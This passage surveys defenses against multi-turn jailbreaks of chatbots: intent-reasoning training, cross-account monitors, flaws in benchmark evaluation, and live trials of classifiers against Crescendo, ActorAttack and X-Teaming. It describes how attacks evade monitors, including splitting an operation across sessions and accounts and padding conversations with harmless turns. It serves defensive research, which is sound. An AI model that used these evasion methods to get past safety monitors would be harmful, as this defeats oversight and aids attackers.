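Other systems have a language model write down its view of the user's aim before it decides. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) uses a separate model, trained on human-annotated dialogues, to find hidden intent and alert the chatbot, and reports a 51.2% reduction in attack success. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains the chatbot to do this itself. At every turn, the chatbot writes an assessment of the user's underlying intent and of whether its help could cause real harm, then commits to complying or refusing before it writes its reply.

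*TRACE* (the system that looks for eleven manipulation cues, not the benchmark of the same name) has the chatbot list the cues, then make the strongest case for a legitimate aim and the strongest case for manipulation. The chatbot rates the plausibility of each case from 1 to 10, then gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5. It answers normally at 1 or 2, gives limited help at 3, and refuses at 4 or 5.

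The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and attacked it with seven multi-turn methods:

| Version | Average attack success | Sensitive but harmless prompts answered fully |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unprotected | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| STAIR, which reasons without comparing two explanations | 31.4% | 53.1% |
| TRACE | 14.5% | 93.3% |

Two of the attack methods were absent from the training data and succeeded 20.0% and 19.2% of the time. This is good evidence that the training generalizes beyond the attacks in its data. The reasoning added an average of 251 tokens per turn in harmless conversations and 521 under attack, so it would delay replies.

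It is less clear how much the innocent explanation contributes. The main results include no version of TRACE without it, and STAIR differs from TRACE in other ways, including its training data. The innocent explanation should be most useful in long, harmless conversations about dangerous subjects, but the harmless prompts in the table were single messages.

### Three questions for the same model

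Prompting a model to think about intent doesn't guarantee a good classifier. Hu and colleagues gave whole conversations to Llama 3.3 70B and had it separately judge the user's true goal, the worst harm that could result, and whether the conversation used known jailbreak tactics. When any one of the three judgments was enough to flag a conversation, recall was only 47.1%, with a false-positive rate of 5.8%.

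The three decisions tended to miss the same attacks. Requiring at least two of them to be positive gave a recall of 37.0%, so only about 10% of the jailbreaks were flagged by exactly one. If the decisions had been independent and equally accurate, a majority recall of 37.0% would mean that each caught about 41% of the attacks, and the recall for any one of them would have been

$$1 - (1 - 0.41)^3 \approx 0.79$$

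Asking one model three questions is therefore a poor substitute for having three different detectors.

Hu and colleagues attribute the low recall to a lack of reasoning about the conversation as a whole. That explanation is doubtful, because this model had the whole conversation and instructions to infer the user's goal. A weak model or a poor prompt seems more likely, since Claude Opus 4.7 caught 78.3% of the jailbreaks at the same false-positive rate. The results don't give a separate recall for the decision about intent, which might have been higher or lower than the recall for the other two decisions.

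### Judging the answers instead of the person

The main objection to this approach is that the classifier is guessing the user's goal. A security teacher, a crime novelist and an attacker may ask the same questions in the same order. If a classifier assumes harmful intent, most of the people it wrongly blocks will be those whose work involves dangerous subjects. Kulkarni and Namer acknowledge that cybersecurity lessons and academic research on attacks could set off false alarms. Asking users to explain their goals doesn't solve this, because attackers can lie.

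One reply is that the verdict can rest on what the answers make possible. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, try to find the earliest turn at which giving the next answer would make the conversation sufficient for a harmful action. If $E$ is 1 when a set of answers is sufficient and 0 when it isn't, the system should step in at

$$t^* = \min\{t : E(a_1, \ldots, a_t) = 1\}$$

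where $a_t$ is the answer that the chatbot is about to give at turn $t$. If that answer would complete the instructions for making a poison, the system withholds it from a curious student and a poisoner alike. The operator doesn't have to decide which of them is asking, and the student still gets the earlier answers.

This reply is strong when the information would be dangerous in almost anyone's hands, but much weaker for the questions about vacations. The answers would be useful to a burglar, but they are also ordinary advice for homeowners, so refusing to give them would be unreasonable. The mention of number 14 matters because it reveals something about the user's aim. A classifier could still judge the request without labeling the user a burglar. The chatbot could decline to help find out whether particular neighbors are away and continue to answer questions about lamps.

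Sufficiency is also hard to judge. Deciding whether four facts about a laboratory technique are enough to cause harm can take expert knowledge, and it depends on what the user already knows. An attacker who has most of the information may need only one more fact, and that fact would look far from sufficient by itself. Researchers with a real need for the dangerous answer would still not get it, so an operator may have to verify their identity and offer them separate access.

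### Requests in separate conversations

A classifier that reads only one conversation can't take into account what the same person requested in another chat or from another account, however well it infers goals.

Attackers have already exploited this limit. Brown and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty targets and split the operation into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, the monitor that caught nearly every attack within one conversation caught only about 20% of attacks spread over several accounts.

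They therefore built a monitor that keeps information across accounts. It scores each new conversation for suspicion and groups it with similar ones, whoever they came from. If several conversations in a group look somewhat suspicious, a language model reads the most relevant ones together and decides whether they belong to the same harmful project. About 99% of the traffic doesn't need this review and has almost no extra delay.

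The researchers hid attacks among harmless conversations and compared this system with a monitor that reads one conversation at a time:

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
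| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

An attack counts as caught if the monitor stops at least one of its harmful requests. The gain is useful but modest, and Brown and colleagues report that it narrows when the volume of harmless traffic is very large. False alarms are also a problem. In a sample of 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, a false-alarm rate of 1.47% would flag about 400 harmless ones. Harmful conversations are probably much rarer on a real service than in this sample.

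The system also caught repeated jailbreak attempts. Attackers tend to reuse versions of the same prompt, and the system groups conversations by similarity, so it can link their attempts even when they open a new chat or account.

But grouping conversations by similarity can put a person's conversation under review partly because of what strangers have asked. A class of students working on the same security exercise could look like a coordinated attack. The monitor also covers only one operator's traffic, so an attacker can still get some of the pieces from another company's chatbot.

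## Measuring detection without being misled

Most published figures for conversation classifiers come from the teams that built them, who usually also chose the test conversations. Even an honest team can get a misleading result this way, because a test set can contain clues to the right answer that are unrelated to harm.

### A test in five steps

1. Fix the label. Decide whether a positive means that the user attempted an attack or that the chatbot gave harmful help, and relabel any source that uses the other definition. Otherwise a classifier can treat two refused attacks in the same way and get one of them wrong.

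2. Split the data by whole conversation and by source. If the first six turns of a conversation are in the training data and the first eight are in the test, the classifier may simply recognize it. Testing on collections that supplied no training data also stops the classifier from relying on a collection's style.

3. Remove test conversations that share an opening or an ending with a training conversation. Hu and colleagues' filter does this well for exact matches, but it misses paraphrases. If an attack and a harmless conversation share an opening on purpose, keep both on the same side of the split.

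4. Set the threshold on separate held-out data that include both attacks and harmless conversations.

5. Report recall at a stated false-positive rate, with a confidence interval for each.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites a similar approach for prompt injection detectors. The evaluation, called Gate AI, fixes one threshold at a low false-positive rate, removes duplicates across datasets, and holds out whole datasets to test whether the threshold still works.

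A threshold chosen without ordinary conversations can fail badly. Mishra and colleagues chose one to catch 90% of the attacks in a set whose "negative" examples included many direct attacks. At the resulting threshold of 0.018, their scoring formula flagged all 120 harmless chats in a sample from ShareGPT. They now recommend setting the threshold on ordinary chats. But they report no false alarms on the same 1,000 chats they used to choose their new threshold of 0.492, so the result partly reflects that choice. A separate sample of chats would have given a fairer estimate.

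Confidence intervals matter because test sets are often small. A classifier that catches 90 of 100 attacks has a recall of 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 83% to 94%. Mishra and colleagues calculate their intervals by bootstrapping. They draw conversations at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until they have a new set of the same size, then recalculate the result. They do this 1,000 times. Drawing whole conversations is important because turns from the same conversation aren't independent evidence.

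Some of the intervals are very wide. On paraphrased text, CRA-Net without its length penalty had a false-positive rate of 24%, with an interval from 0.8% to 61%, which its AUROC of 0.931 does not reflect.

### Testing on a source the classifier has never seen

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much holding out whole sources matters. He collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and trained linear probes on the activations of several language models. With Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the data and tests on the rest, gave an AUROC of 0.996. Holding out one whole dataset at a time lowered it to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8 to 16.5 points.

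Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones, so a probe could label their prompts correctly just by recognizing the dataset. Fomin trained a classifier to identify a prompt's dataset, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Datasets with both kinds of prompt had the problem too, and accuracy on one of them fell by 25 points when he held it out of training. Reweighting the examples and other standard remedies did not eliminate the drop in accuracy.

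These were single prompts. The problem may well be worse for conversations, which contain more clues to their source, such as their length and the chatbot's writing style. In the *DeepContext* benchmark, for example, each of the ten sources supplied either only attacks or only harmless conversations.

### One flag is enough

A live classifier produces a score at every check, but a test usually needs one verdict per conversation. The common solution is the any-turn rule, which counts a conversation as flagged if any score crosses the threshold. This rule suits a classifier that blocks messages, because a low score at turn 4 doesn't help a user whose harmless message was blocked at turn 3.

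False alarms add up under this rule. If each check has a false-positive rate $f$ and the errors are independent, the rate for a conversation with $n$ checks is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If a classifier has a 1% chance of a false alarm on each turn, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.99^{20}$, or about 18%, over twenty turns and 39% over fifty. To keep the rate at 1% for a whole twenty-turn conversation, the classifier could raise a false alarm on only about 0.05% of turns.

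Real errors aren't independent, because a classifier that rereads the same odd remark at every turn tends to repeat its mistake. This keeps the share of harmless conversations flagged at least once below 18%. If all the errors fell in the same few conversations, the share would stay at 1%. Finding the actual figure requires running the classifier on whole harmless conversations and counting how many it flags at least once.

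Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*, used the any-turn rule to test 13 models that forecast whether a discussion on Reddit will end in a personal attack. The models flagged between 33% and 56% of the discussions that stayed civil. This was partly because the researchers chose thresholds for the best accuracy on a set where half of the discussions ended in an attack, which gives false alarms less weight than they would have if most discussions stayed civil. But the rule also contributes because, as *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* (2026) points out, a single anomalous score at turn two is enough to flag a civil discussion, however low the later scores are.

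People raise far fewer false alarms on this task, according to *Wait! There's a Way Out* (2026), because they hold off when they expect the tension to subside. Adding a similar rule to a forecasting model substantially reduced its false positives without making its forecasts less accurate. A safety team could use such a rule to decide which conversations to send to reviewers. Using it to decide when to block a conversation is riskier, since the chatbot may give the harmful answer while the classifier waits.

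### When attacks are rare

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless conversations, and one conversation in 10,000 is an attack. A million conversations then contain 100 attacks and 999,900 harmless conversations:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless conversations | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, or about one in 112. If the 1% false-alarm rate applied to each turn, and every conversation had twenty turns with independent errors, there would be about 182,000 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 2,000 would be real.

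One real alarm in 112 may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a second, more careful check, but it would be a terrible basis for closing accounts. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. To be 95% confident that a classifier's true rate was that low, the team would have to test it on about 33,000 harmless conversations, even if it flagged none of them.

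### A benchmark that rewards counting

The any-turn rule also tends to give longer conversations higher scores. In the *DeepContext* benchmark, attacks have a median of seven turns and harmless conversations have a median of four. A classifier that scored every turn at random would get an AUROC of 0.64 on conversations of these lengths, because the highest of the eleven scores would belong to the attack seven times out of eleven.

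Mishra and colleagues found a much worse case in a public set of 1,800 conversations derived from CoSafe. All 750 positives have three user turns, and all 1,050 negatives have one, so a program that only counts user turns gets an AUROC of 1.0. The negatives also include many direct attacks, so a good detector of harm would lose points for flagging them.

Their weighted average of topic drift, disclosure and compliance looked nearly perfect on this set, because a conversation with one message has barely had a chance to drift. When Mishra and colleagues replaced the negatives with 132 harmless ShareGPT chats that also had three user turns, the result collapsed:

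| Test | Counting user turns | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| CoSafe attacks against single-message negatives | 1.0 | 0.9999 |
| CoSafe attacks against three-turn ShareGPT chats | 0.5 | 0.083 |
| Synthetic attacks against harmless twins | 0.5 | 0.598 |

Mishra and colleagues report the flaw themselves and don't use the first row as a main result. To fix it, they used the 1,200 synthetic conversations in the last row, where an attack and its harmless twin both have eight user turns, so counting turns is no better than guessing.

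The repair introduced a different clue, because the attacks and the twins came from different sentence templates, which a classifier could learn to recognize. There were only 75 templates, and the 1,200 conversations contain 9,600 user messages but only 1,197 distinct ones. The most common message appears 200 times. Although the researchers split the data by whole conversation, many of the test sentences must also have appeared in training.

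GPT-4o-mini then wrote eight paraphrases of each template, which raised the number of distinct user messages to 3,359. CRA-Net's AUROC on requests split into pieces fell from 0.959 to 0.417, worse than guessing. This test may still be too easy, because the training and test conversations drew on the same pool of paraphrases. A stricter split would keep each template and all its paraphrases in either the training set or the test set.

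An easy precaution with any new benchmark is to test a few classifiers that deliberately ignore most of each conversation's content. One could count turns, another could count words, and a third could read only the first message. If any of them does well, a high score on that benchmark is weak evidence that a classifier can detect harm.

### How soon the flag comes

Turns to detection is the number of the turn at which a classifier first flags an attack, usually averaged over the attacks it catches. Leaving out the missed attacks makes the average misleading. Suppose a test has four blatant attacks and six gradual ones:

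| Detector | Blatant attacks | Gradual attacks | Recall | Mean turns to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Flagged at turn 2 | Never flagged | 40% | 2.0 |
| B | Flagged at turn 2 | Flagged at turn 6 | 100% | 4.4 |

Detector A looks more than twice as fast as detector B, although B is at least as fast on every attack. Qwen3Guard's apparent speed in the *DeepContext* benchmark probably has the same explanation.

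Hu and colleagues' definition avoids this by setting the detection time of a missed attack to infinity. A single missed attack then makes the average infinite, but the median is still usable if the classifier catches more than half of the attacks. For Qwen3Guard, which missed most of the attacks, the median would be infinite. A fuller report would give the share of attacks caught by turn 2, turn 4 and so on, all at the same false-positive rate. In the invented example, both detectors catch 40% by turn 2, and only B catches more after that.

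A comparison of how early classifiers flag conversations has to include their false-positive rates, because a classifier that flags everyone at the first turn gives the earliest possible warning. In Tran and colleagues' test, the model that gave the longest warning, an average of 4.7 comments before the attack, also flagged 56% of civil discussions.

Papers also use the term in conflicting ways. In *DeepContext*, a lower number is better. Mishra and colleagues define their version as the turns remaining before the labeled onset of the attack, which would make a higher number better. Elsewhere, they count the turns remaining before the end of the conversation, and in another passage they treat an increase as a delay. None of these numbers directly measures whether the flag came in time. A flag at turn 4 is useful if the chatbot would have given harmful help at turn 8, but too late if it already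 did so at turn 2.

### Stored transcripts and live attackers

Most of these tests replay stored transcripts. The team runs a classifier on finished conversations and records which ones it flags. Because every classifier gets the same text, replay is the best way to compare two of them or to check whether an update has made one worse. It is also the practical way to measure false alarms on thousands of ordinary conversations.

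A live attacker who sees a refusal can reword the request, slow down or start again, but the attacker in a stored transcript can't react. Hu and colleagues assume an attacker who adapts each message to the earlier replies, yet they test on stored conversations. A recall of 90% in such a test is therefore an estimate for attackers who have never encountered the classifier.

The replies in a transcript can also make results misleading. They may come from a weaker chatbot that revealed more than the operator's chatbot would. A classifier that reads both sides of the conversation then gets evidence it wouldn't have in actual use.

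Scripted changes to stored attacks are a partial remedy. Mishra and colleagues insert harmless turns between the suspicious ones, paraphrase messages so that the topic seems to change less, and remove names from the chatbot's replies. This tests resistance to three known tricks, but not to whatever an attacker would try after those had failed.

A live attack can prove that a classifier is beatable and give some idea of the effort required. Fomin reports that Nasr and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve recent defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection by adapting their attacks to each one. A live test in which nobody succeeds is weaker evidence, because the result depends on the attackers' skill, time and reward. Live tests are also poor for close comparisons between classifiers, since each one faces different attacks.

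Replaying recorded live attacks against a new classifier favors that classifier, because the attackers adjusted their messages until they got past the old one and would have adjusted them differently for its replacement. A fair comparison needs new attackers for both classifiers. It also needs both thresholds set in advance to give the same false-positive rate on ordinary conversations, because otherwise the classifier that blocks more harmless users will tend to look more secure.

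## How much harm is prevented when the classifier guards a live model

A classifier can detect an attack without preventing any harm. It may flag the attack only after the chatbot has given the dangerous answer, or it may just add a warning to a message that the chatbot then answers anyway. Stored transcripts can't be used to measure prevention, because the replies in them stay the same whatever the classifier does. The direct way to measure it is to run the same live attack with and without the classifier and count the harmful replies.

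Attackers who adapt to the model's replies also succeed more often than scripted ones. When Sheoran and Hao sent GPT-4.1-mini prewritten follow-up messages, 58.6% of its fourth replies were unsafe. When the attacker read each reply and chose its own tactics, the figure was 78.8%. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a larger gap for a model with circuit breakers, which are trained to disrupt the model's internal activations when it starts to produce harmful content. Single-message attacks on such a model had succeeded 3.8% of the time on average, but automated Crescendo attacks of up to ten turns succeeded 54.2% of the time. Circuit breakers aren't a classifier, but the result is a good reason not to infer live performance from simpler tests.

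### A warning before each medical question

Sheoran and Hao repeated their live attack on GPT-4.1-mini with a classifier in front of the model. The classifier was also GPT-4.1-mini, prompted to read each user message with the conversation so far and choose one of six labels: harmful advice, misdiagnosis, unlicensed practice, misinformation, discrimination or benign. Any message not labeled benign got a safety tag in front of it.

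| User message | Unsafe replies without tags | Unsafe replies with tags | Classifier chose the right category | Classifier chose "benign" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.8% | 17.2% | 95.5% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 77.7% | 46.1% | 62.4% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 77.5% | 29.0% | 52.8% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 78.8% | 26.6% | 48.5% | 1.5% |

By the fourth message, the classifier chose the right category less than half the time, yet the tags cut unsafe replies by 52 percentage points, or about two thirds. A wrong harmful category counts as an error in the accuracy figure, but it still gives the chatbot a warning, even if a question about vaccine myths gets a tag about prescribing drugs. Half of the fourth messages got the wrong harmful category, and only 1.5% got "benign", so about 98.5% would have received a tag. Two thirds of the wrong categories were "unlicensed practice", probably because the attacker's questions had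 begun to resemble requests for a prescription.

But a tagging rate this high makes the trial a poor test of the classifier. Every conversation was an attack, so a program that put a warning on every message might have done just as well. Sheoran and Hao don't report comparing the classifier with such a program.

The live trial used the classifier that flagged 45% of harmless messages. Sheoran and Hao also tested a classifier based on Claude Sonnet, which flagged 16% of harmless messages and missed only 0.86% of harmful ones, but they tested it only on single messages and never with the chatbot. It might have prevented as much harm with fewer false alarms, but nobody has measured this. Sheoran and Hao also didn't measure how a mistaken tag affects an answer. A tag doesn't block anything, so some users who sent harmless messages might notice only a more cautious reply.

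Measuring success at the fourth reply also makes the protection look more effective. An attacker needs only one unsafe answer, and 46.1% of the second replies were unsafe even with tags, so at least 46.1% of the protected conversations included an unsafe reply. Missed messages explain little of this. If the classifier missed 7.1% of second messages in the protected conversations too, at least 39% of those conversations produced an unsafe reply to a message that carried a warning. Preventing those replies would have required changing what happened after a flag, because the classifier had already caught the messages.

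GPT-4o-mini both played the attacker and judged the replies, which could have made its judgments lenient. Since it judged both conditions, the difference between their rates is more reliable than either rate alone.

A live trial can also look successful because the attacker stopped attacking. When Sheoran and Hao used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the attacker in another experiment, it refused to write 53.9% of the fourth messages, and their software passed the refusals to the chatbot as if a user had written them. GPT-4o-mini never refused, so this problem doesn't affect the results for tags.

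### Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming

*SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* also tested warnings, but against general-purpose attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the attacker, and GPT-4.1 was one of three protected models. The paper tested six moderators in turn. Each read the dialogue and added a warning to the user's message when it detected a risk. One of them was STREAM, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained on 2,177 labeled dialogues.

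With STREAM guarding GPT-4.1, the average success rate of the three attacks fell from 83.3% to 40.7%, a reported relative reduction of 51.2%. Nearly all of the improvement came from Crescendo, which fell from 88% to 18%, and ActorAttack, which fell from 62% to 14%. X-Teaming still succeeded 90% of the time. Training mattered, because the same small model without it only lowered the average to 79.3%. However, some of the training dialogues came from ActorAttack, so that attack wasn't new to STREAM.

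The protected model also mattered. Crescendo succeeded 48% of the time when STREAM guarded o4-mini, another OpenAI model. The two models may respond differently to a warning, or their replies may have led to conversations that were harder for STREAM to judge.

These figures are rough. All the success rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 attacks per result, so the true rate for the 18% result could easily be anywhere from 10% to 31%. The researchers also counted an attack as successful only if the reply got the worst score on a ten-point scale, so less severe harmful replies counted as successes for the defense.

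The paper reports no false-alarm rate, but its results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, are indirect evidence of false alarms. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.2% with STREAM but stayed above 90% with each of the other five moderators. STREAM probably added warnings to some harmless exam questions.

*TRACE* trained a chatbot to weigh innocent and manipulative explanations and also tested other defenses on the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. The tests used 120 harmful requests and seven attacks. One defense was Llama Guard 3, which read the whole conversation after each reply and replaced any reply it flagged with a refusal. Llama Guard 3 lowered the attacks' average success rate from 74.9% to 55.1%. It helped a good deal against Crescendo and ActorAttack but hardly at all against X-Teaming, which succeeded on 107 requests instead of 109.

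The rates in this trial look high partly because Crescendo got three tries per request and needed only one success. Llama Guard reduced the attack success rate per request from 74.2% to 49.1%. If the tries were independent, the rate per try would have fallen from about 36% to 20%. Operators need the rate per try to estimate how many conversations end in harm, and the rate per request if they expect attackers to keep trying.

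The researchers also tested a filter from *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness Against Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2026). The filter represents the conversation as a state and blocks messages that it predicts would move that state into an unsafe region. Hu, Robey and Liu report that it protects better than lightweight guard models. In the *TRACE* trial, attacks succeeded against it 50.6% of the time on average, less often than against Llama Guard. The rate varied widely by attack, with 7.5% for ActorAttack and 60.0% for Crescendo, although the filter's training data included both.

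### Harmful rates with and without a classifier

The table gives the rate at the fourth reply for the medical trial and the attack success rate for the others. These measures differ, so the change within a row is more meaningful than a comparison between trials.

| Attack | Protected model | Classifier and its input | After a flag | Before | After | False positives | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
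| Medical pressure | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini, whole conversation | Warn | 78.8% | 26.6% | 45% of single messages | Sheoran and Hao |
| Crescendo | GPT-4.1 | STREAM, whole dialogue | Warn | 88% | 18% | Not reported | STREAM's developers |
| ActorAttack | GPT-4.1 | STREAM, whole dialogue | Warn | 62% | 14% | Not reported | STREAM's developers |
| X-Teaming | GPT-4.1 | STREAM, whole dialogue | Warn | 100% | 90% | Not reported | STREAM's developers |
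| Crescendo | GPT-4.1 | Llama Guard 3, whole dialogue | Warn | 88% | 76% | Not reported | STREAM's developers |
| ActorAttack | GPT-4.1 | Llama Guard 3, whole dialogue | Warn | 62% | 58% | Not reported | STREAM's developers |
| X-Teaming | GPT-4.1 | Llama Guard 3, whole dialogue | Warn | 100% | 98% | Not reported | STREAM's developers |
| Crescendo | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Guard 3, whole conversation and reply | Replace the reply | 74.2% | 49.1% | 2.7 points fewer full answers | *TRACE* researchers |
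| ActorAttack | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Guard 3, whole conversation and reply | Replace the reply | 45.0% | 20.8% | 2.7 points fewer full answers | *TRACE* researchers |
| X-Teaming | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Guard 3, whole conversation and reply | Replace the reply | 90.8% | 89.2% | 2.7 points fewer full answers | *TRACE* researchers |
| Crescendo | Llama 3.1 8B | Hu, Robey and Liu's filter, dialogue state | Filter the turn | 74.2% | 60.0% | 5.5 points fewer full answers | *TRACE* researchers |
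| ActorAttack | Llama 3.1 8B | Hu, Robey and Liu's filter, dialogue state | Filter the turn | 45.0% | 7.5% | 5.5 points fewer full answers | *TRACE* researchers |
| X-Teaming | Llama 3.1 8B | Hu, Robey and Liu's filter, dialogue state | Filter the turn | 90.8% | 85.8% | 5.5 points fewer full answers | *TRACE* researchers |

"Full answers" refers to sensitive but harmless prompts, 93.0% of which the unprotected Llama model answered fully. These were single prompts, as were the harmless messages in the medical trial. The three trials therefore measure the benefit of classifiers over several turns but their effect on harmless use over only one, and none reports how often a classifier wrongly interrupts a long, harmless conversation.

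No row is fully independent, either. Sheoran and Hao tested their own defense, as did STREAM's developers, and the other rows come from researchers who were promoting a rival defense. Anthropic's and OpenAI's published tests don't measure how well the companies' classifiers stop gradual attacks in particular.

### Warning or blocking

Two of these trials used the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, one to warn the model and the other to replace its replies. The warnings reduced Crescendo's success rate by 14% of its original value, and the replacements by 34%. The reductions were 6% and 54% for ActorAttack, and about 2% in both trials for X-Teaming.

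This fits the medical trial, where many unsafe replies followed a warning. If a classifier replaces a flagged reply, the user can't get that reply, even if the chatbot would have ignored a warning. But the two results are hard to compare because the protected models and the harmful requests were different, and *TRACE* instructed Llama Guard to consider where the conversation was heading. In *TRACE*, Llama Guard also read the reply, which often makes harm much easier to recognize. A proper test would keep the model, the attacker and the classifier the same and change only what happens after a flag.

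*TRACE* includes a version of the control that the medical trial lacks. In one condition, it used no classifier and put a safety reminder around every user message, with instructions to consider the whole conversation. Average attack success fell to 44.0%, lower than with Llama Guard (55.1%) or the filter (50.6%). However, the model fully answered only 61.1% of harmless prompts, down from 93.0%. With Llama Guard, it fully answered 90.3%.

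At least for this small model, putting a warning on every message stopped more attacks than either classifier. The classifiers' advantage was that they spared harmless users the warning. The missing false-alarm figures are therefore a serious problem, because without them a good classifier can look the same as a constant warning.

The researchers' own system, which can give a limited answer instead of refusing, did better than all of these. Attacks succeeded 14.5% of the time on average, with no loss of full answers. During attacks, the system allowed 97% of first messages and declined 76% of seventh messages. An operator can't conclude from this that adding a limited answer to an ordinary classifier would help as much, because the researchers also retrained the model and didn't test it without the limited-answer option.

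They also calculated how much each defense raises the cost of an attack. If $b$ is the average effort spent on each request and $S$ is the success rate, the cost of one success is

$$c = \frac{b}{S}$$

Effort is measured in turns for X-Teaming and Crescendo, and in separate attempts for ActorAttack. With Llama Guard, a successful attack took 1.7 times as much effort as before for Crescendo, 2.2 times for ActorAttack and 1.0 times for X-Teaming. With the constant reminder, it took 3.7, 4.1 and 1.7 times as much, respectively. Even a fourfold increase is unlikely to deter an attacker who has automated the work.

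### Review by a person, and a perfect score in simulation

An operator can also send flagged conversations to a person. *CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) includes this step in a design for government chatbots with seven layers of defense. Patil simulated four of the layers: pattern matching, a comparison of each message with known kinds of attack, a running risk state and an anomaly detector.

The risk state is a number between 0 and 1. Each suspicious message adds

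$$\Delta r = 0.4\,\delta\alpha + 0.15\,q + 0.2\,e + 0.03\,m$$

where $\delta$ is how far the topic has drifted, $\alpha$ is the message's similarity to attacks, $q$ is 1 if the message looks manipulative and 0 otherwise, $e$ is a score for escalation, and $m$ is the number of signs of manipulation so far. If $\alpha$ is below 0.1, the system halves the increase. A clearly harmless message lowers the state by 0.03.

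Suppose a manipulative message has $\delta = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $e = 0.3$. The first such message adds 0.34 to the state. A second adds 0.37, which brings the state to 0.71, just above the alert level of 0.7. It would then take seven harmless messages to lower the state to 0.50, where closer monitoring ends.

The system has three responses. It passes a message if no layer detects a problem. If only the comparison with known attacks detects one, the system flags the message, so the chatbot still answers but a person may review the conversation later. It blocks the message if there is supporting evidence, such as a pattern match, an earlier flag in the same conversation or a risk state above 0.5. The system offers blocked users another route, such as a human agent.

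Patil reports that the system blocked all 40 Crescendo conversations, detecting them at turn 4.8 on average in conversations that averaged 11.6 turns. The conversations were scripts that Patil generated, and no chatbot answered them, so there were no harmful replies to prevent. With only 40 conversations, the 95% interval for the block rate is 91% to 100%, even for scripts of this kind.

The scripts may also have been easy to classify. The attacks had 10 to 15 turns and the harmless conversations had 3 to 10, and the anomaly detector uses the number of turns as a feature. The risk state also caught all 40 without using the turn count directly, so length can't be the whole explanation. But Patil's self-made single prompts were easier to detect than public ones. The system detected 70.0% of Patil's imitations of JailbreakBench prompts and 47.0% of the actual prompts.

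The system wrongly blocked about 21 of the 150 harmless multi-turn conversations, a rate of 14.0%. The overall false-positive rate of 2.9% is misleading for anyone who runs a chatbot with long conversations, because the other 570 of the 720 harmless cases were single messages or came from single-prompt collections, and the system blocked none of them. The multi-turn rate could be higher on new conversations, since Patil had calibrated the anomaly detector on the same 150.

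In a small follow-up with a real model, Patil sent 30 of the 194 attacks that the system had missed to TinyLlama, a weak model with 1.1 billion parameters, which complied with 26. Patil estimates from this that 23.5% of all 716 attacks in the simulation would succeed. That estimate treats every flagged attack as stopped, but the chatbot still answers messages that are flagged without being blocked, and these made up 43.6% of the attacks. If TinyLlama complied with those as often as with the missed ones, about 61% of the attacks would succeed.

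The difference between 23.5% and 61% depends on layers that Patil didn't simulate, including human review. None of the live trials measures its effect either. Patil assumes that reviewers would miss 5% of attacks and take 2 to 15 minutes per case. If the system holds the reply until the reviewer decides, review can block attacks, but harmless users who set off a false alarm also have to wait. If the chatbot answers in the meantime, an automated attacker could finish the conversation before a reviewer opens it.
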